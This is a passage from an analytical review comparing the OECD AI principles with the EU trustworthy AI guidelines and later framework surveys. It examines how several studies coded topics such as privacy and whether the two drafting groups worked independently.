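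The EU assessment list has no OECD counterpart. Gasparotti considers the main difference between the texts to be that the EU group turned its principles into requirements and then into questions a developer can answer. The OECD Council left practical guidance for later and, as of July 2019, had set no date for it. Gasparotti nevertheless considers both texts vague and expects organisations to have considerable discretion in applying either.

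The EU requirements have no counterpart to the OECD's advice to governments on matters such as research funding and support for displaced workers. Gasparotti leaves this half of the Recommendation out of the comparison, so the finding of "no major difference" applies only to the principles.

Gasparotti also argued that the EU guidelines still mattered even though the G20 had just endorsed the OECD's wording, because the two texts were so similar that the OECD could use the EU questionnaire as a template for its own guidance. The paper also opposes making the EU guidelines binding. Gasparotti's policy argument depends on the similarity between the texts, though this does not make the comparison wrong.

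### Hagendorff's comparison of 22 guidelines

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared more documents in less detail, checking 22 guidelines for 22 issues. The preprint (Hagendorff, 2019) covered 21 guidelines, and the journal version added the AI Now Institute's 2019 report.

Hagendorff searched Google and several academic databases, followed up references, and checked the results against an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit. He left out documents that were more than five years old, not in English, or about a single country. He made exceptions for texts representing the EU, the United States and China, which he calls the three largest AI "superpowers". He included the OECD principles because of their "supranational character".

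He marked an issue only if a guideline explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph. Isolated mentions did not count unless the guideline was so short that it contained nothing else. This rule is stricter than the one in the large reviews, where a single phrase could be enough.

The OECD text is 3,249 words long and received 12 marks, while the EU guidelines are 16,546 words long and received 9. In the preprint table, both have marks for privacy, accountability, fairness, transparency, safety, human oversight and human autonomy. Only the OECD text has marks for the common good, solidarity and the future of employment, and only the EU guidelines have one for explainability.

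Hagendorff recorded whether a guideline discussed an issue, not how well, so his marks do not show that the OECD text is more thorough. Most of the extra length of the EU guidelines goes into explaining how to meet the requirements. Marks per word are no better as a measure, since Microsoft's principles have 6 marks in 75 words and would score far higher than either the OECD or the EU text. The OECD's word count is far too high for the five principles alone, which fit on about a page, so Hagendorff must have included the recommendations to governments, where employment is a main subject.

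Hagendorff seems to have coded a draft of the EU guidelines, not the final text of April 2019. His reference for them, in the journal version too, is a 2018 "Working Document for stakeholders' consultation", and the same words are on the title page of the European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), dated 18 December. The EU column is also blank for "common good, sustainability, well-being", although societal and environmental well-being is one of the seven final requirements. The totals of 12 and 9 therefore most likely compare a finished OECD text with an EU draft that the expert group later revised.

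### Why studies disagree about what the OECD text contains

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, concluded that the OECD principles include neither privacy nor responsibility. Burle and Cortiz, in *Mapping Principles of Artificial Intelligence*, compared six sets of principles, including those of the EU, Google and Microsoft, and also found no privacy in the OECD's. However, both Hagendorff and Fjeld and colleagues marked privacy as present. All four studies examined the principles as adopted in 2019.

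| Study | OECD wording it used | Privacy | Explainability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | The whole Recommendation | Present | Not marked | Present |
| Tidjon and Khomh | The five headings | Missing | Present | Present, but responsibility missing |
| Burle and Cortiz | A short summary on the OECD website | Missing | No separate label | Present |

Tidjon and Khomh collected 100 documents and websites, with principles from 29 countries, and searched for keywords such as "fairness" and "transparency". They identified eleven "global principles" that were common on most continents, then checked whether international organisations had them too. For the OECD, they listed only the headings of its five principles. No heading mentioned privacy in 2019, so they reported privacy as missing.

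Tidjon and Khomh's finding that the OECD principles omit responsibility depends on treating it as separate from accountability, which they did find in the text. Jobin and colleagues put the two under one label, and by that rule the OECD's fifth principle would be enough to count responsibility as present. Tidjon and Khomh are also inconsistent, since they use responsibility to cover the OECD's first principle.

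Their search method would have produced a different result if they had applied it to the full text. They identified responsibility by searching for any word containing "responsib", which would have matched "responsible stewardship" in the title of the OECD's first section and "responsible disclosure" in Principle 1.3. A search for "privacy" would also have found a match.

They also examined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative, and listed the same five headings for it. This time they reported only responsibility as missing and did not mention privacy, so they reached two different findings from the same headings.

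Burle and Cortiz marked "Privacy & Security" as "Not included" in the OECD principles because they relied on the OECD's web page, which condensed each principle into a sentence or so and left out privacy. The summary does say that systems must work in a "secure and safe way", but they counted this under reliability and safety. A reader who sees "Not included" could wrongly infer that the OECD ignored security as well.

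Hagendorff's marks are harder to explain, although he worked from the full document. The OECD text mentions privacy several times, but always in passing, so a strict application of his rule might have left it unmarked. Explainability is in the heading of Principle 1.3, and the text below it deals with helping people understand outcomes. He does not discuss this decision, but perhaps he looked for the word itself, which does not occur in the body of the principle, or thought transparency already covered the passage.

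### A 2025 comparison with UNESCO and NIST

The 2024 revision put the word "privacy" in the heading of Principle 1.2, which should have ended the disagreement about it. However, *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) again omits the OECD from its list of frameworks that have privacy in common.

Their survey compares the OECD principles with UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the 2023 risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and summarises the comparison in a Venn diagram. All three frameworks share subjects such as safety, accountability, transparency, explainability and fairness. The OECD and UNESCO also share sustainability and giving priority to humans, while only NIST and UNESCO share privacy.

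The survey's own description of the OECD principles contradicts the diagram. Gadekallu and colleagues mention privacy under two of the five principles, accountability and "Fairness and Human-centered values". Adding privacy to the OECD circle would move it to the centre of the diagram, among the subjects all three frameworks share.

They mention the May 2024 update in their history of trustworthy AI but still use headings close to those of 2019. They also say the OECD named its principles the "OECD framework for classifying AI systems". That is a separate OECD tool, published in 2022, for describing systems by features such as their data and tasks.

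The choice of frameworks also affects the result. Gadekallu and colleagues considered a fourth framework, from IEEE, but left it out of the diagram because it had no unique aspects. Leaving out a framework because it is too similar to the others makes the field look more varied than it is. Their finding that the OECD and UNESCO texts share most subjects is plausible, but the survey is poor evidence for any more exact claim.

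### Independent judgment or shared drafting

The OECD and EU texts may be similar because separate groups of experts considered the same problems and reached the same conclusions, in which case each text supports the other. But if the groups shared members, sources or drafts, the second text adds less support, because a mistake or blind spot in one could easily have passed into the other.

The membership lists show that the two groups overlapped. Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at the French institute Inria, belonged to both, and in the OECD group she helped lead the subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. The OECD also lists two European Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, as members of its group. Gasparotti sees the presence of people from the Commission, IEEE and UNESCO as a sign that the OECD worked closely with its partners to align the principles.

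The timing also allowed the EU draft to influence the OECD principles. The draft came out in December 2018, between the second and third of the OECD group's four meetings, so the group's members could read it before they finished. The final EU guidelines cannot have shaped the OECD draft, because the responsible committee had approved it three weeks before they came out.

The texts themselves contain little evidence about this. The OECD's preamble refers to work in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora" without naming any. Its background notes mention the EU only as one of the bodies whose work the OECD should take into account from then on. The EU group finished before the OECD had adopted a text it could cite.

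Both groups could also draw on the same earlier documents. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) studied 88 documents on AI ethics and policy and found that many cite one another. European Commission documents, for example, acknowledge IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and IEEE's managing director sat in the OECD group. The paper also found that most of the public bodies behind such documents are in wealthy countries, so some agreement may come from similar backgrounds even without copying.

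Still, the wording suggests that the OECD did not simply copy the EU guidelines. Both texts are organised around "trustworthy AI", but the OECD did not adopt the EU's list of requirements or, in 2019, its term for human oversight. Nor does the OECD text reproduce the EU's wording in the way the G20 annex reproduces the OECD's. The groups behind the OECD and EU texts also differed in membership. By Gasparotti's count, government representatives made up 46% of the OECD group and none of the EU group, where industry was the largest category at 42%. The fact that such different groups accepted similar principles is some evidence that the principles have wide appeal.

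Two groups that shared some members and sources therefore probably each wrote their own text. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single document would be, but weaker than two independent ones.

The 2024 revision brought the OECD's wording closer to the EU guidelines, which already contained the phrases "human agency and oversight" and "capabilities and limitations". The OECD does not say where it found either phrase. A new comparison would find a closer match than in 2019, but it would be wrong to treat this as new independent confirmation.

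Hagendorff suggests another reason why guidelines in general resemble one another. The issues they name most often, such as accountability, fairness and privacy, are ones for which engineers have or can develop technical fixes. If he is right, writers working independently could produce similar lists because they all started from problems that looked solvable, and those lists could still be incomplete.

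### The political case for coordinated agreement

Independence may be the wrong test for governments. A treaty is not usually discounted because its parties talked before signing it. The OECD negotiations were meant to get governments to accept a common text, and governments were more likely to support one they had worked out together than one they received from outside. The Commission's involvement makes the OECD text weaker as independent confirmation of the EU guidelines, but it may have made the EU's support easier to secure. Public Finance Focus' *AI 'must put people first'* (2019) reports that the principles had the Commission's backing when the OECD adopted them.

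The best evidence that this kind of agreement has practical effects concerns the OECD's definition of an AI system, not its values. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the definition in their laws, regulations or guidance. A company that operates in several of these places benefits more if they all use the same definition to decide which systems their rules cover than if each uses a good definition of its own.

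Gasparotti is sceptical about how far the agreement on values goes. G20 leaders promoted "regulatory sandboxes" in the same paragraph in which they welcomed the principles, and Gasparotti regards these sandboxes as temporary national ways around existing standards. The objection also applies to the OECD text, which recommends that governments consider controlled environments for testing AI. A sandbox need not suspend any ethical requirement, but a non-binding text could not stop a government from using one to do so.

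Schiff and colleagues point out that organisations can also publish principles to appear responsible or to claim leadership. They suggest several features that may make a document more likely to achieve its aims, including wide reach, specific recommendations, enforcement, monitoring and follow-up. The OECD principles do well on reach, monitoring and follow-up but poorly on specificity and enforcement. The EU guidelines are more specific because they include an assessment list, but they are not binding either.
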